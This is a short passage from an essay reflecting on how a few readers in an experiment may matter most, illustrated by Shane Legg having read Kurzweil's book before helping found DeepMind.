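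Those three might matter more than everyone else in the experiment, and it could take years to find out. Shane Legg read Kurzweil's book long before he helped found DeepMind. A researcher who questioned him the day after he finished it would have recorded one more reader who expected rapid progress in AI.
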